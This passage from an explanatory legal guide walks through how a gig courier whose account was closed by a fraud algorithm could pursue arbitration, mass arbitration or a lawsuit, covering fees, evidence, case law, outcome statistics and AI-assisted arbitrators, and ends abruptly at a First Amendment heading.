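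The first two answers decided the motion. Vanison argued that the agreement was one-sided and harsh, and that the 30-day opt-out window was too short. Those were objections to the arbitration agreement, and the delegation clause left them for the arbitrator to decide. A separate challenge to that clause would at least have gone to the judge, though the chance to opt out would have counted against him. His opt-out window after the 2022 update had closed more than two years before the first complaint.

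Kelly paused the lawsuit instead of dismissing it. If the arbitrator finds the agreement invalid, Vanison may be able to return to court. If the arbitrator upholds it, the arbitrator will decide the discrimination claim in private. If the courier's case also took eight months from filing to order, the courier would lose about $24,000 in income before anyone considered whether the fraud score was right.

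## Bringing an individual arbitration

If the clause holds, the courier can still take the claim to an arbitrator individually. The procedure depends on the organisation named in the contract. Two of the best known in the United States are the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit, and JAMS, which handles customer arbitrations under Amazon's terms of August 2026. The steps below follow the AAA's rules for workplace cases, though a contract can change some of them.

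### From the notice to the preliminary hearing

If the contract requires a notice of dispute, the courier sends that first. The notice should give the date of the closure, the $640, the income lost so far and the outcome the courier wants. The courier should keep proof that the notice was delivered, because the company may argue that the courier skipped this step. The arbitrator can settle that argument.

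The courier then files a demand for arbitration with the American Arbitration Association (AAA) and sends the company a copy. The demand describes the dispute, states the amount at stake and the remedy sought, and includes the arbitration agreement. The AAA's *Employment/Workplace Arbitration Rules and Mediation Procedures* (2026) cover independent contractors who work as individuals, but not those who have incorporated. The company has 14 days to answer. If it doesn't answer, the AAA assumes it disputes the claim, and the courier still has to present evidence, because an arbitrator can't rule against a company just because it didn't take part. If either side goes to court within the first 30 days, the AAA suspends the case for 90 days.

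Next, both sides receive the same list of possible arbitrators, usually 10 according to the American Arbitration Association (AAA)'s *Employment & Workplace Dispute Resolution*. Each side has 14 days to strike out names and rank the rest, and a courier who misses that deadline is treated as accepting everyone on the list. California law requires arbitration organisations to publish data on their consumer cases, including the company's and arbitrator's names. The AAA's report also covers workplace cases, so the courier can check how often each candidate has decided the platform's cases. Arbitrators must also disclose any relationship that might cast doubt on their impartiality.

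The arbitrator then holds a preliminary hearing, normally by conference call, to set dates and decide what documents the two sides must exchange. A courier losing $700 a week may want the account reopened in the meantime. The arbitrator can grant temporary orders, including injunctions. Before the AAA has appointed an arbitrator, an emergency arbitrator can act, but only if the contract allows it or both sides agree to it after the dispute begins. The courier would also have to show "immediate and irreparable loss", which is difficult when a later payment could make up for the lost income.

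### Who pays

Arbitration organisations make the company pay most of the cost when an individual files. The table draws on the American Arbitration Association's *AAA Administrative Fee Schedule for Employment/Workplace Arbitrations*, its *Consumer Arbitration Rules and Mediation Procedures Administrative Fee Schedule* (2026) and JAMS's consumer standards (2025).

| Type of case, one arbitrator | Individual pays at most | Company pays |
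|---|---|---|
| AAA, workplace | $350 | $2,100 to file, $750 if the case lasts 90 days, and the arbitrator's own rate |
| AAA, consumer | $225 | $375 to file, $1,400 for case management, $500 for a hearing, and $300 an hour for the arbitrator |
| JAMS, consumer | $250 | Everything else |

The AAA may waive the individual's fee for hardship. A losing courier doesn't have to cover the company's share of these fees unless the arbitrator finds the claim frivolous or meant to harass.

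A shopper's dispute that took ten hours of an AAA arbitrator's time would cost the business $5,275, even if the shopper wanted only $640. In a workplace case, the company owes its $2,100 as soon as the AAA confirms that the filing is complete, even if the two sides settle the next day. These fees give the courier some leverage before filing, and lawyers increase it by filing thousands of claims at once. But a company that paid everyone who threatened to file would also be paying fraudsters.

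A company that refuses to pay its arbitration fees may lose its right to arbitrate. If the AAA stops handling a case over unpaid fees, the courier may go to court. The NCLC, a consumer-law centre, lists other grounds on which consumers can avoid arbitration, such as a company's failure to register its clause with the AAA.

Business users get much less help with fees. Under the American Arbitration Association's *Commercial Arbitration Rules and Mediation Procedures Administrative Fee Schedules* (2025), whoever files a claim pays the whole initial fee. An incorporated courier or a seller whose payout a marketplace has frozen could face this schedule.

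### Evidence about the algorithm

To challenge a fraud score, the courier needs records that only the platform holds.

| Record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Event logs | Whether location, login or delivery data are wrong, or came from someone else |
| The score and its inputs | Which facts made the account look suspicious |
| The threshold | How far above the cut-off the courier was |
| The model version | Whether the company has since corrected or replaced the model |
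| Reviewer notes | Whether a person examined the case, and what that person saw |
| Error rates | How often the system flags honest couriers |

AAA rules require each side to hand over the documents it intends to rely on. This may not help the courier much, because the company can rely on a manager's statement that the account "showed signs of fraud" and leave out the logs. To get anything more, the courier has to ask the arbitrator, who can order the company to produce documents that the courier can't readily get and reasonably believes exist and matter to the outcome. The arbitrator can also order sworn questioning of witnesses before the hearing, but the rules tell arbitrators to keep the process quick and economical, and a party can usually demand more in court.

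A narrow request is more likely to succeed. A courier could ask for "the score, inputs and reviewer notes for my account on the day you closed it", which fits the rule well. A request for the source code is likely to start a long dispute, and few couriers could use the code without an expert.

The company may object that its fraud system is a trade secret, or that disclosure would teach cheats how to avoid detection. The second concern is valid for thresholds and lists of signals, but much weaker for the courier's own delivery logs. The rules let the arbitrator order disclosure under conditions that keep the documents confidential. If the company deliberately defies an order, the arbitrator may assume that the missing records would have hurt its case.

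A system's error rate can determine whether its flag proves fraud. In the earlier example, the system closed 9,000 fraudsters' accounts and 9,900 honest ones. An arbitrator who knew only that the system had flagged the courier would put the chance of fraud at 48%. A civil claim generally has to be more likely true than not, so the flag alone wouldn't prove fraud. After the human review in that example, 81% of the remaining closures were right, so a flag upheld on review would be much stronger evidence. But if the contract lets the company close accounts on suspicion, even a 48% chance of fraud could be enough to justify closing one.

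### The hearing and the award

The hearing normally takes place by video. The courier presents evidence first, then the company, and each side can question the other's witnesses. The formal rules of evidence don't apply, so either side can submit a photograph or screenshot with little formality. A courier who needs an interpreter has to find and pay for one.

The arbitrator must normally issue a written award within 30 days of closing the hearing, with reasons unless everyone agrees to do without them. AAA rules let the arbitrator grant any remedy that a court could have granted, but some remedies are easier to win than others:

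- **Released funds.** The $640 is the simplest, because it is pay for finished work.
- **Lost income.** The courier has to show that the closure broke the contract or the law, and then get past any liability cap. Other earnings usually count against the claim, so a courier who found work at $400 a week would claim $300 a week, not $700.
- **Reinstatement.** An arbitrator may be able to order it, but judges have traditionally been reluctant to force people to keep working together, and a company with sole discretion could close the account again.
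- **A change to the system.** This is rare. Many contracts limit the arbitrator to relief for the one person who filed, and the arbitrator has usually seen only that person's records.

### Overturning an award

Section 10 of the FAA lets a court set aside an award on four grounds:

- A party obtained the award through corruption, fraud or undue means.
- An arbitrator was corrupt or evidently biased.
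- The arbitrator's misconduct harmed a party's rights, for example by refusing to hear important evidence.
- The arbitrator exceeded the powers that the parties gave, or failed to make a final and definite award.

The FAA's grounds for overturning an award don't include a mistake about the law or the facts. In *Hall Street Associates v. Mattel* (2008), a landlord and its tenant had agreed that a judge could overturn an arbitrator's award for legal error. The Supreme Court held that parties can't add to the FAA's grounds by contract, although it left open whether state law might offer broader review. The award would probably stand if the arbitrator misunderstood the fraud score, but the courier could argue for overturning it under the third ground if the arbitrator refused to look at the courier's photograph of the handover.

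An arbitrator's bias is hard to prove. The court papers that Honeycutt (2026) filed with the Supreme Court include a California ruling on an award in favour of the bank Chase. Honeycutt argued that the arbitrator had hidden conflicts of interest, disregarded the law and favoured the bank. The court rejected every argument and held that an arbitrator didn't have to disclose close working relationships with parties unconnected to the case.

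The FAA gives the losing side three months to ask a court to set aside an award. A federal court can hear the request only if the request itself provides a basis for jurisdiction, as the Supreme Court held in *Badgerow v. Walters* (2022), so a courier with a $4,840 dispute would normally go to state court. These limits also protect a courier who wins, because the company can't reargue the case on appeal.

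### Whether the case is worth bringing

The courier can estimate the value of a claim as *V* = *pA* − *F* − *T*, where *p* is the chance of winning, *A* the award, *F* the filing fee and *T* the value of the time the case takes. If the fee is $350 and the courier spends 25 hours on the case, valued at $20 an hour, costs come to $850. The award is the $640 plus $700 for each lost week.

| Lost weeks in the award | Award | Value at a 20% chance | Value at 40% | Value at 60% | Chance needed to break even |
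|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $640 | −$722 | −$594 | −$466 | Over 100% |
| 6 | $4,840 | $118 | $1,086 | $2,054 | 18% |
| 26 | $18,840 | $2,918 | $6,686 | $10,454 | 5% |
| 74 | $52,440 | $9,638 | $20,126 | $30,614 | 2% |

A claim for the $640 alone isn't worth bringing on these terms, even for a courier who is certain to win. With a fee waiver and a simple case that takes ten hours, it would be worth bringing if the courier had about a one-in-three chance of winning.

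The larger figures are optimistic. The last row corresponds to 17 months, the AAA's median time to an award in workplace cases closed in 2025, and few couriers would go that long without other work. A $100 cap on damages would limit the award to $740, however many weeks were lost, and the claim would lose money again. The two parts of the claim also have different chances of success. If the courier has a 60% chance of recovering the $640 but only a 20% chance of recovering 26 weeks of income, the case is worth about $3,200 instead of $10,454. None of these figures includes the value of getting the account back.

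A lawyer working for a third of the award might need 40 hours, at $300 an hour, to obtain and interpret the platform's records. At a 60% chance of winning, the award would have to reach $60,000, or about 85 lost weeks, for the lawyer's expected share to cover that $12,000 of work. Most couriers with an ordinary contract claim would therefore have no lawyer. Some laws, including many on discrimination and unpaid wages, make a losing company pay the worker's lawyer. If the lawyer could collect the $12,000 from the company as well as a third of the award, a claim for 26 lost weeks would cover the work at about a 66% chance of winning.

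Small-claims court is often better than arbitration for a short closure. The American Arbitration Association's *Consumer Dispute Resolution* explains that the association's consumer rules let a person choose small-claims court even when the clause covers the dispute. A courier would have to check the contract. Suppose the court charges $75, the case takes ten hours and the limit is $5,000. At a 60% chance of winning, a claim for six lost weeks is worth about $2,630 in small-claims court and $2,054 in arbitration. From the eighth week, the limit makes arbitration the better choice. The comparison assumes equal chances, but the chance may be lower in small-claims court if the judge won't order the company to produce its records.

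### What the outcome figures show

Most cases never reach a decision. The AAA reports that 77% of the employment cases it closed in 2025 settled before an award, which makes win rates hard to interpret. Suppose 1,000 couriers file claims, of whom 770 settle and 130 give up. Arbitrators decide the other 100 cases, and couriers win 30, a win rate of 30%. If the settlements were generous, 800 couriers benefited, but if they were worth almost nothing, only 30 did. Settlement amounts are usually confidential, so outsiders can't tell which happened. Companies also have reason to settle the strongest claims, which leaves weaker ones for the arbitrator.

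In 2015 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer finance, published a study of arbitration that was an early attempt to measure outcomes. It examined 1,060 AAA disputes filed in 2010 and 2011 over products such as credit cards and payday loans. Arbitrators decided about a third. They ruled on consumers' claims in 158 cases and gave the consumer some relief in 32, or 20%. Companies did far better on their claims against consumers, which were mostly for debts, and debts are often easy to prove. The study is now old, and it did not cover platform work.

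The AAA closed 9,532 individual consumer cases in 2023, of which 51% settled and 13% ended in an award, according to the American Arbitration Association (2024). Consumers won $25.9 million. The median award was $6,253, but the average was $138,307 because one award of $15.6 million made up 60% of the total. Dividing the total by the average suggests that about 190 consumers won money, or 2% of the cases closed. For 2024, figures in the American Arbitration Association's *2024 Consumer Dispute Resolution Infographic* (2025) imply about 270 money awards, with a median of $6,642. The total for 2025 was $26.7 million, according to the American Arbitration Association's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). For a courier, the medians are a better guide than the totals.

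Industry groups read the evidence more favourably. The Institute for Legal Reform (2022), which belongs to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, compared arbitration with litigation from 2014 to 2021.

| Measure | Arbitration | Litigation |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers who won | 41.7% | 29.3% |
| Employees who won | 37.7% | 10.8% |
| Median award to a winning consumer | $20,356 | $6,669 |
| Median award to a winning employee | $142,332 | $68,956 |
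| Median time, employee wins | 623 days | 578 days |

These figures fairly rebut the claim that individuals always lose in arbitration, but they don't show that the same person would do better there, because people who arbitrate may have different claims and the figures again omit settlements. The institute also concluded that employees spend less time in arbitration, which is true of the average (659 days against 715) but not the median.

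The AAA similarly compares its 17 months to an award with 34 months to a trial in federal court. But few lawsuits reach trial, and a small wage claim would seldom be in federal court.

Companies that appear often before the same arbitrators, known as repeat players, may gain an advantage. Alexander Colvin and Mark Gough studied more than a decade of AAA employment cases in *Individual Employment Rights Arbitration in the United States* (2015). An employee had a 17.9% chance of winning when the employer was appearing before an arbitrator for the first time, and a 4.5% chance after the employer had appeared 25 times. Arbitrators may favour companies that bring them work, but large employers may also have better lawyers or settle more of the cases they expect to lose. The figures alone aren't enough to separate these explanations.

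Few people file for arbitration at all. A 2020 report on digital markets by staff of the House Judiciary Committee found that only 163 Amazon sellers began arbitration between 2014 and 2019, while the number of sellers was growing by hundreds of thousands a year. Some sellers no doubt settled their disputes inside Amazon, and others had none. Still, that is a very low number for a marketplace that can suspend accounts and hold money, and the cost of filing is a likely reason.

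### Arbitrators that use AI

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) introduced its AI Arbitrator in November 2025. The software, trained on the reasoning of human arbitrators, analyses the documents and helps draft the award, and a human arbitrator evaluates the record and makes the decision. The AAA first offered it for two-party construction disputes in which the parties submit only documents. The National Law Review puts the limit at $25,000. Participation is voluntary, according to the AAA's *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, and the AAA's *AI Arbitrator* page now also lists commercial cases.

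In the AAA's early tests, the system cut costs by 35–45% and time by 20–25% compared with ordinary documents-only cases. Such savings would help someone with a $640 claim, but nothing suggests that workplace disputes are eligible yet. A courier's case may also require the arbitrator to decide whether to believe the courier's account of a delivery, and the National Law Review expects human arbitrators to keep cases that depend on credibility. If the system ever takes deactivation cases, a human arbitrator who merely approves its draft would have the same weakness as an internal reviewer who sees only the score.

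Arbitrators may also use AI on their own initiative. In April 2025, John LaPaglia, a consumer who had lost antitrust and warranty claims against Valve, which runs the game shop Steam, asked a federal court in California to set aside the award because he alleged that the arbitrator had handed the decision to AI. According to SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, the arbitrator issued the 29-page award over the Christmas holidays, 15 days after the final briefs. LaPaglia also alleged that the arbitrator had talked about using ChatGPT for writing and wanting to finish before a trip.

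In a passage quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), LaPaglia's side reported ChatGPT's assessment that one paragraph of the award looked machine-written. This is weak evidence because chatbots are unreliable at identifying who wrote a text. The stronger allegation was that the award relied on facts that neither side had put in the record, which would be a problem whoever wrote it.

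Valve argued that the federal court lacked jurisdiction, and the judge dismissed the case on technical grounds on 9 December 2025 (Simson, 2025, *Judge Won't Nix Alleged AI-Tainted Award In Gaming Fight*). The dismissal left open whether an arbitrator who lets AI decide a case has exceeded the powers the parties granted. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian court has since set aside an award for relying too heavily on AI, and raises the question of how anyone would detect such reliance without obvious errors in the text. At the preliminary hearing, a courier can at least ask the arbitrator to disclose any use of AI and to rely only on evidence that both sides have seen.

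## Bringing many claims at once: mass arbitration

A courier with only $640 at stake has little reason to file alone, but a law firm can file for thousands of couriers at once. In a mass arbitration, thousands of people with similar complaints bring individual demands against the same company at about the same time. Each demand is a separate case, so a class-action waiver doesn't prevent it. The company has to pay most of the fees in every case, and the total can exceed everything the claimants are asking for. This can put pressure on the company similar to that of the class action it used the waiver to avoid.

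### What 5,000 demands cost

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) charges special fees when 25 or more people file similar demands through the same lawyers, or through lawyers who coordinate. According to a comparison on JD Supra, which publishes law firms' articles, until January 2024 a company facing a mass consumer filing paid between $100 and $325 to open each case, with lower rates for later cases, plus $1,400 per case for case management. Under the AAA's *Consumer Mass Arbitration and Mediation Fee Schedule* (2026), the company first pays a flat $8,125, however many people file, and larger charges follow only if the cases go forward.

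The table shows the total a company would have paid by each stage if 5,000 people filed, assuming the AAA appoints the arbitrators directly and each hearing lasts one eight-hour day.

| Stage reached | Before January 2024 | Current schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants file | $875,000 | $8,125 |
| Cases go forward individually | $875,000 | $875,000 |
| AAA appoints arbitrators | $7,875,000 | $3,125,000 |
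| AAA schedules hearings | $10,375,000 | $6,125,000 |
| Arbitrators hold every hearing | $22,875,000 | $18,125,000 |

These are consumer fees. Couriers would probably come under the American Arbitration Association's *Employment/Workplace Mass Arbitration and Mediation Fee Schedule* (2024), which has the same initial flat fees but may have different later ones.

If the platform had withheld $640 from each of the 5,000 couriers, it would owe them $3.2 million. Under the current fee schedule, it would pay almost that much just to have arbitrators appointed, and under the old one it would have paid more than twice as much. Taking every case through a hearing would now cost the platform $3,625 per courier, even if it won them all, so a company that cared only about money would settle for any smaller amount.

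The couriers' side also pays fees, starting with $3,125 and reaching $650,000, or $130 per courier, by the time arbitrators are in place. A law firm usually advances the money, so it needs to expect a large settlement or many awards.

The AAA's 2024 changes mainly postponed and reduced the early fees. Goodwin's *Updated AAA Rules and Fees Could Change* (2024) calculated that a company facing 10,000 consumer claims would pay about 62% less to reach the stage where it can contest them. The flat fee also covers the appointment of a process arbitrator, who can decide early whether the demands meet the filing requirements. The company pays that arbitrator's hourly rate, but can raise a common defect once instead of in every case.

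### DoorDash, Uber and Amazon

In 2019, thousands of DoorDash couriers who said the company should have classified them as employees filed individual arbitration demands with the AAA. Under its own arbitration clause, DoorDash owed $1,900 per case, or almost $12 million in total. It refused to pay, citing defects in the filings, and the AAA closed the cases.

In *Abernathy v. DoorDash* (2020), couriers asked a federal court to enforce DoorDash's arbitration clause, while the company wanted to resolve their claims through a class settlement in another case. Judge William Alsup ordered DoorDash to arbitrate individually with 5,010 of them. He called it hypocrisy for the company to seek a class-wide solution after denying one to its workers.

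DoorDash had meanwhile rewritten its terms to send new disputes to CPR, another arbitration organisation. CPR's protocol for mass claims began with ten test cases. DoorDash's lawyers had discussed a draft of the protocol with CPR.

Uber has faced mass filings from both drivers and customers. In 2019 it said it expected to pay $146 million to $170 million to settle with most of the roughly 60,000 drivers who had sought or planned to seek arbitration over their status as contractors. That is at least $2,400 per driver, including lawyers' fees. Uber continued to classify its drivers as contractors.

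In 2020, Uber Eats waived delivery fees for Black-owned restaurants, and about 31,000 customers filed arbitration demands alleging that this discriminated against other restaurants' customers. Uber sued the AAA, arguing that its fees far exceeded the cost of handling nearly identical cases. In *Uber Technologies v. American Arbitration Association* (2022), a New York appeals court refused to block the fees, reasoning that they resulted from Uber's own decision to prohibit class claims. That reasoning applies even if the customers' complaint was weak.

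The 75,000 Alexa demands against Amazon came from customers who said the voice assistant had recorded them without consent. The filing fees came to tens of millions of dollars, according to lawyers cited by Morton, and Amazon dropped arbitration on 3 May 2021. When it brought arbitration back in August 2026, a spokesperson told Bensinger that the clause would give customers a "fast, cost-effective way to resolve disputes". That may be true for a customer with a single complaint, but the new terms also contain rules that would have made the Alexa filing much cheaper for Amazon, so cost was probably a large part of the decision.

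### Batches, test cases and conditions for filing

Under Amazon's new terms, PPC Land explains, the minimum batch size rises with the number of similar demands:

- 25 claims per batch for smaller filings
- 100 if customers file more than 500 demands
- 500 if they file more than 2,500

Each batch has one arbitrator and one set of administrative fees. The 75,000 Alexa demands would have formed at most 150 batches, so Amazon would have paid at most 150 sets of fees instead of 75,000.

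Batching can also delay claims if each batch must wait for the one before it. Amazon's terms would split a filing of 5,000 into at most ten batches, and PPC Land's detailed account mentions no rule that one must finish before the next begins. Even if all ten ran one after another, at four months each, they would take 40 months, compared with about 67 years if the same claims were heard in consecutive batches of 25.

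JAMS, which handles Amazon's cases, leaves the grouping of cases to an official called a process administrator. Its *Mass Arbitration Procedures and Guidelines* (2024) require neither mediation nor test cases, and their stated aim is for arbitrators to hear cases "as soon as practicable".

Other contracts make people wait while a few cases, called bellwethers, go first to help both sides estimate what the rest are worth. The mobile-game company's clause in *Pandolfi v. Aviagames* (2025) had each side choose ten cases to go first. If the parties couldn't resolve the rest, each side chose another ten, until none remained. The company owed no AAA fees on a case until one side selected it, which removed most of the financial pressure. With 5,000 claims, this process would take 250 rounds of 20 cases, and at four months per round the last players would wait more than 83 years.

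The Ninth Circuit found this unfair, partly because the delay could discourage players from filing. The delay also affected the delegation clause, since a player might wait years for an arbitrator to decide whether the arbitration agreement was valid. Judge Chen, whose ruling the court upheld, had earlier rejected a similar clause in a Verizon wireless contract that could have made some customers wait 150 years.

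The law firm O'Melveny concludes from such rulings that courts tend to reject clauses that require endless rounds of test cases, especially if the time limit for bringing a claim keeps running. It says courts have generally accepted clauses that let batches proceed at the same time, or that follow a few test cases with mediation for everyone and pause the time limits meanwhile.

Companies also try to reduce the number of claims before anyone files. Mondaq's *Mass Arbitration* lists contract terms that require claimants to supply evidence first or certify that their claims are genuine. Amazon's 60-day notice procedure can have the same effect. Such steps can expose false claims, but they also take time and paperwork. If 5,000 couriers each spent an hour on them, they would do 5,000 hours of unpaid work before the first arbitration began.

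### New Era's rules in *Heckman v. Live Nation*

Live Nation, the concert promoter that owns Ticketmaster, tried a more ambitious solution. In 2021 it was asking a court to send ticket buyers' antitrust claims to individual arbitration, and it expected many demands if it succeeded. It turned to New Era ADR, a new arbitration company that offered clients a "critical prophylactic measure" against mass arbitration.

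Live Nation became New Era's first subscriber on 21 June 2021, and New Era published its rules for mass consumer claims later that day. On 2 July, Ticketmaster began requiring customers to use New Era for disputes over past and new purchases. Using the website counted as agreement, although customers often had to return to it to use tickets they had already bought.

If about five or more cases raised common issues, New Era's process worked like this:

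1. New Era grouped the cases and one arbitrator took charge of the whole group.
2. Each side chose a test case, and the arbitrator decided how to select a third.
3. The arbitrator decided the three cases in private. The decisions became precedents for the rest of the group, including people who joined later.
4. Everyone in the group had to take part in one settlement conference.
5. Only after that could a claimant ask to leave, by showing that their case had no issues in common with the test cases.

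In *Heckman v. Live Nation Entertainment* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that both the delegation clause and the arbitration agreement as a whole were unconscionable. Judge Fletcher, who wrote the opinion, criticised four features of the process.

The test cases could defeat the claims of people who had received no notice of them and had no chance to be heard. Members of a class action normally get notice, a chance to be heard and a right to opt out. The company would know what evidence had decided the test cases, but the other claimants would have no right to see it.

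The limits on evidence were also too severe. Claimants had no right to demand documents, and each side could normally submit no more than ten files of 25 pages. Live Nation's appeal brief, which dealt only with whether the case belonged in arbitration, was 82 pages long.

In practice, the right to appeal favoured Ticketmaster. Either side could appeal against an injunction, but neither could appeal against an arbitrator's refusal to grant one, and customers were the ones likely to ask for injunctions.

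New Era could also override a claimant's decision to disqualify an arbitrator. Live Nation didn't dispute that this and two other parts of the selection process conflicted with California law.

Live Nation argued that federal courts also handle similar lawsuits together, through multidistrict litigation. Fletcher replied that those lawsuits remain separate, that the rulings are public and that unresolved cases usually return to their original courts for trial. Live Nation also argued that New Era's arbitrators could choose not to follow the test cases. Fletcher thought they would almost always follow them, because the process would otherwise have little purpose.

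The Ninth Circuit gave a second, independent reason for its decision. The Supreme Court's ruling in *Concepcion* protects class-action waivers in traditional arbitration between two parties, but the Ninth Circuit concluded that New Era's process was "not arbitration as envisioned by the FAA" (quoted in Inside Class Actions, *Ninth Circuit Holds Arbitration Agreement with Certain Mass Arbitration Protocols Unenforceable*, 2024). The FAA therefore didn't displace the California rule at issue in *Concepcion*. Judge VanDyke agreed with the result but would have relied only on the ground that the FAA doesn't apply to this kind of mass arbitration.

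In October 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Live Nation's appeal, leaving the ruling in force in the Ninth Circuit without endorsing it.

Lawyers who defend companies argue that the Ninth Circuit's decision has limited reach. Class Defense Blog's *Ninth Circuit Holds That Arbitration Agreement Adopting New Era's Mass Arbitration Rules* (2024) calls the decision flawed and says that it rests on the unusual features of New Era's rules. The law firm Mayer Brown, which runs the blog, represented the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in the case.

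The argument is persuasive about the four unfair features. Under Amazon's terms, for example, an award in one customer's case has no effect on another's. The second reason for the decision is harder to limit to New Era, because a customer could argue that 500 claims before one arbitrator aren't traditional two-party arbitration either. Fenwick's *Ninth Circuit Nixes Live Nation's 'Unconscionable' Arbitration Agreement* advises companies to look for procedures in their terms that might restrict individual, two-sided arbitration.

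### When a company doesn't pay

About 50,000 people demanded arbitration with Samsung, alleging that its devices had collected their facial data in violation of Illinois law. The AAA asked Samsung for more than $4 million in initial fees and closed the cases when the company refused to pay. A trial judge ordered Samsung to arbitrate with thousands of the claimants and pay its share of the fees.

The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, reversed that order in *Wallrich v. Samsung* (2024). The claimants had submitted lists of names and addresses along with Samsung's terms, but had not adequately proved that each of them had an agreement with the company. The court also held that the contract left fee disputes to the AAA, which had already used that authority when it closed the cases.

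Couriers should find it easier than phone owners to prove they have a contract, because they can produce earnings statements and messages from the platform. The ruling on fees is a bigger obstacle. In *Frazier v. X Corp.* (2025), the Second Circuit also refused to let claimants use the FAA to make a company pay arbitration fees. The National Law Review described the decision as a blow to lawyers who threaten companies with mass fees.

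In California, workers and consumers can also go to court if the company that wrote the clause hasn't paid its arbitration fees within 30 days of the due date. In *Hohenshelt v. Superior Court* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that the FAA doesn't displace this rule. But it read the law as allowing courts to excuse a late payment unless the company acted wilfully, fraudulently or with gross negligence. A court might therefore excuse a bookkeeping mistake, but probably not a decision to ignore 5,000 invoices.

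Lower initial fees may make such refusals less common. Labaton's *What's Notable In JAMS' New Mass Arbitration Rules* argues that companies have less reason to default when the first bill is small. Labaton represents claimants, but its argument is consistent with the AAA's figures, since few large companies would risk losing the right to arbitrate to save $8,125.

The organisations that charge these fees depend on the companies that name them in contracts. Consumers have filed an antitrust suit against the AAA, alleging that it has monopolised consumer arbitration and favours the businesses that choose it. Its bills to Uber and DoorDash are evidence against simple favouritism. The 2024 fee cuts are more ambiguous, because they helped companies but also made starting a mass arbitration cheaper for both sides.

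### Claims that nobody has checked

Companies complain that some law firms file without checking whether their clients have a claim. In *Mass Arbitration Update*, Ranlett, Miller and Friedman (2025) accept that claimants may legitimately share lawyers, but accuse some firms of using the fees to pressure companies and of filing for fictitious people. According to JD Supra's *The AAA Enacts Mass Arbitration*, lawyers have filed for people who weren't customers of the company or had never agreed to arbitrate with it.

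These critics represent or advise businesses, but their complaint has some support. Samsung said its records showed that some people on the claimants' list were dead and others weren't its customers. False claims also harm genuine claimants by giving the company a reason to contest every name.

The AAA now requires lawyers to affirm that the details of each case are correct to the best of their knowledge, and JAMS requires a sworn declaration. These requirements should deter lawyers from inventing clients, but they may do less to prevent careless filing, because a lawyer who hasn't asked for any documents may not know of errors.

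Fraud accusations are especially hard to check. In the earlier example, 48% of the closed accounts belonged to fraudsters, so if a random 5,000 of the affected users joined a mass filing, about 2,400 of them would be fraudsters. A law firm could confirm that each client had an account and lost it, but it couldn't reliably identify the fraudsters without the platform's logs. The company would owe the same fees for their claims as for the others.

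### What mass filing can reveal about an algorithm

A law firm representing 5,000 couriers can split the expense of investigating a fraud system and compare cases, which one courier can't do. If an expert charged $200,000 to examine the model, each courier's share would be $40. A single account closure after a faulty GPS trace may look like an isolated error, but 300 closures after the same app update would suggest a software defect. The firm would need permission to share records between cases to use that pattern, and confidentiality orders might prevent it.

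Batching claims could help, because an arbitrator reviewing 500 closures may notice a fault that 500 separate arbitrators would each treat as a one-off. The arbitrator would still usually be unable to change the threshold for everyone else.

Mass arbitration mostly creates pressure to settle. Suppose the platform offers $1,500 to each of the 5,000 couriers. The total of $7.5 million is less than half the cost of holding every hearing. A courier who has lost six weeks of work would receive less than a third of the $4,840 at stake, and only $1,000 after paying a lawyer a third of the settlement. A courier who had cheated would receive the same amount. Couriers' accounts could stay closed, and the public would probably learn nothing about how often the system was wrong.

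The public ruling in *Abernathy* addressed whether DoorDash had to arbitrate, but not whether its couriers were employees. Uber's settlement with its drivers also left their employment status unresolved.

Mass filing has sometimes made a company give up arbitration, allowing cases to be heard in public. After Amazon gave up arbitration in 2021, its customers could bring class actions in open court for five years. A company with Amazon's new batching rules has much less reason to do the same.

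## Going to court when no clause applies

If a company would have won in court anyway, its arbitration clause takes little from the user beyond a public hearing. Facebook's terms send disputes to courts in northern California, so its cases show how users fare without such a clause. People whose accounts are terminated sue there and usually lose. Goldman writes in *Meta Defeats Two More Account Termination/Content Removal Lawsuits* that two cases decided in April 2026 failed "like dozens before them".

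### Bans and removed posts

The usual reason is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996. As Judge Nelson (2024) recounts in *Calise v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, a New York court in 1995 treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of a libellous message because it had removed other messages as offensive, and Congress feared that companies would stop moderating. Under the statute, no online service may "be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided.

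A company can use this defence if it runs an online service, the lawsuit treats it as a publisher, and the content came from someone else. In a lawsuit over a ban, the content came from the user who is suing. Deciding whether to carry a person's posts is a publisher's decision, so the defence usually applies.

Louis Ligon, a candidate for the Georgia state senate, tried to get around Section 230 by arguing that Meta had created the moderation algorithm itself, so his case wasn't about someone else's content. In May 2024 he paid Meta $653 for six advertisements that should have run on Facebook for ten days. According to his complaint, they ran for part of one day. Meta then permanently suspended his campaign pages and personal profiles, and the links for appealing didn't work. In *Ligon III v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), the Northern District of California rejected his argument because a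 company that uses an algorithm to decide what stays up is still acting as a publisher, unless the algorithm helps create the content. Bad faith wouldn't have changed the result, because the publisher provision of Section 230 has no good-faith requirement.

Ligon's constitutional claims failed because Meta is a private company, and hosting other people's speech doesn't make it part of the government.

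The contract was a separate obstacle, because Meta's advertising rules let it remove any advertisement "for any reason, in our sole discretion". Contract law requires both sides to act in good faith, but judges won't use that duty to forbid something the contract expressly allows. The court dismissed the whole suit in April 2026, nearly two years after the suspension, but let Ligon try again on his contract claims.

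Meghan Murphy, a Canadian writer, had faced the same two obstacles in *Murphy v. Twitter* (2021), after Twitter banned her over posts about transgender women. A California appeals court held that Section 230 barred her claims and that Twitter's terms allowed it to suspend accounts "for any or no reason".

Users who lose business through a ban have done no better in court. In November 2025 a judge dismissed a suit by a man named Karam, who could no longer advertise on Facebook. Goldman writes in *Another Facebook Account Termination, Another Failed Lawsuit* that the judge relied on Section 230 and enforced terms that excluded claims for lost profits. In a 2026 decision published by the New York State Courts, a judge dismissed a complaint about a deleted account because the user had agreed to terms that let Meta disable it.

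None of these rulings depended on whether the ban was a mistake. A user who could prove that software had misread a post would probably have lost in the same way, so an arbitration clause would have left that user only slightly worse off.

### The First Amendment

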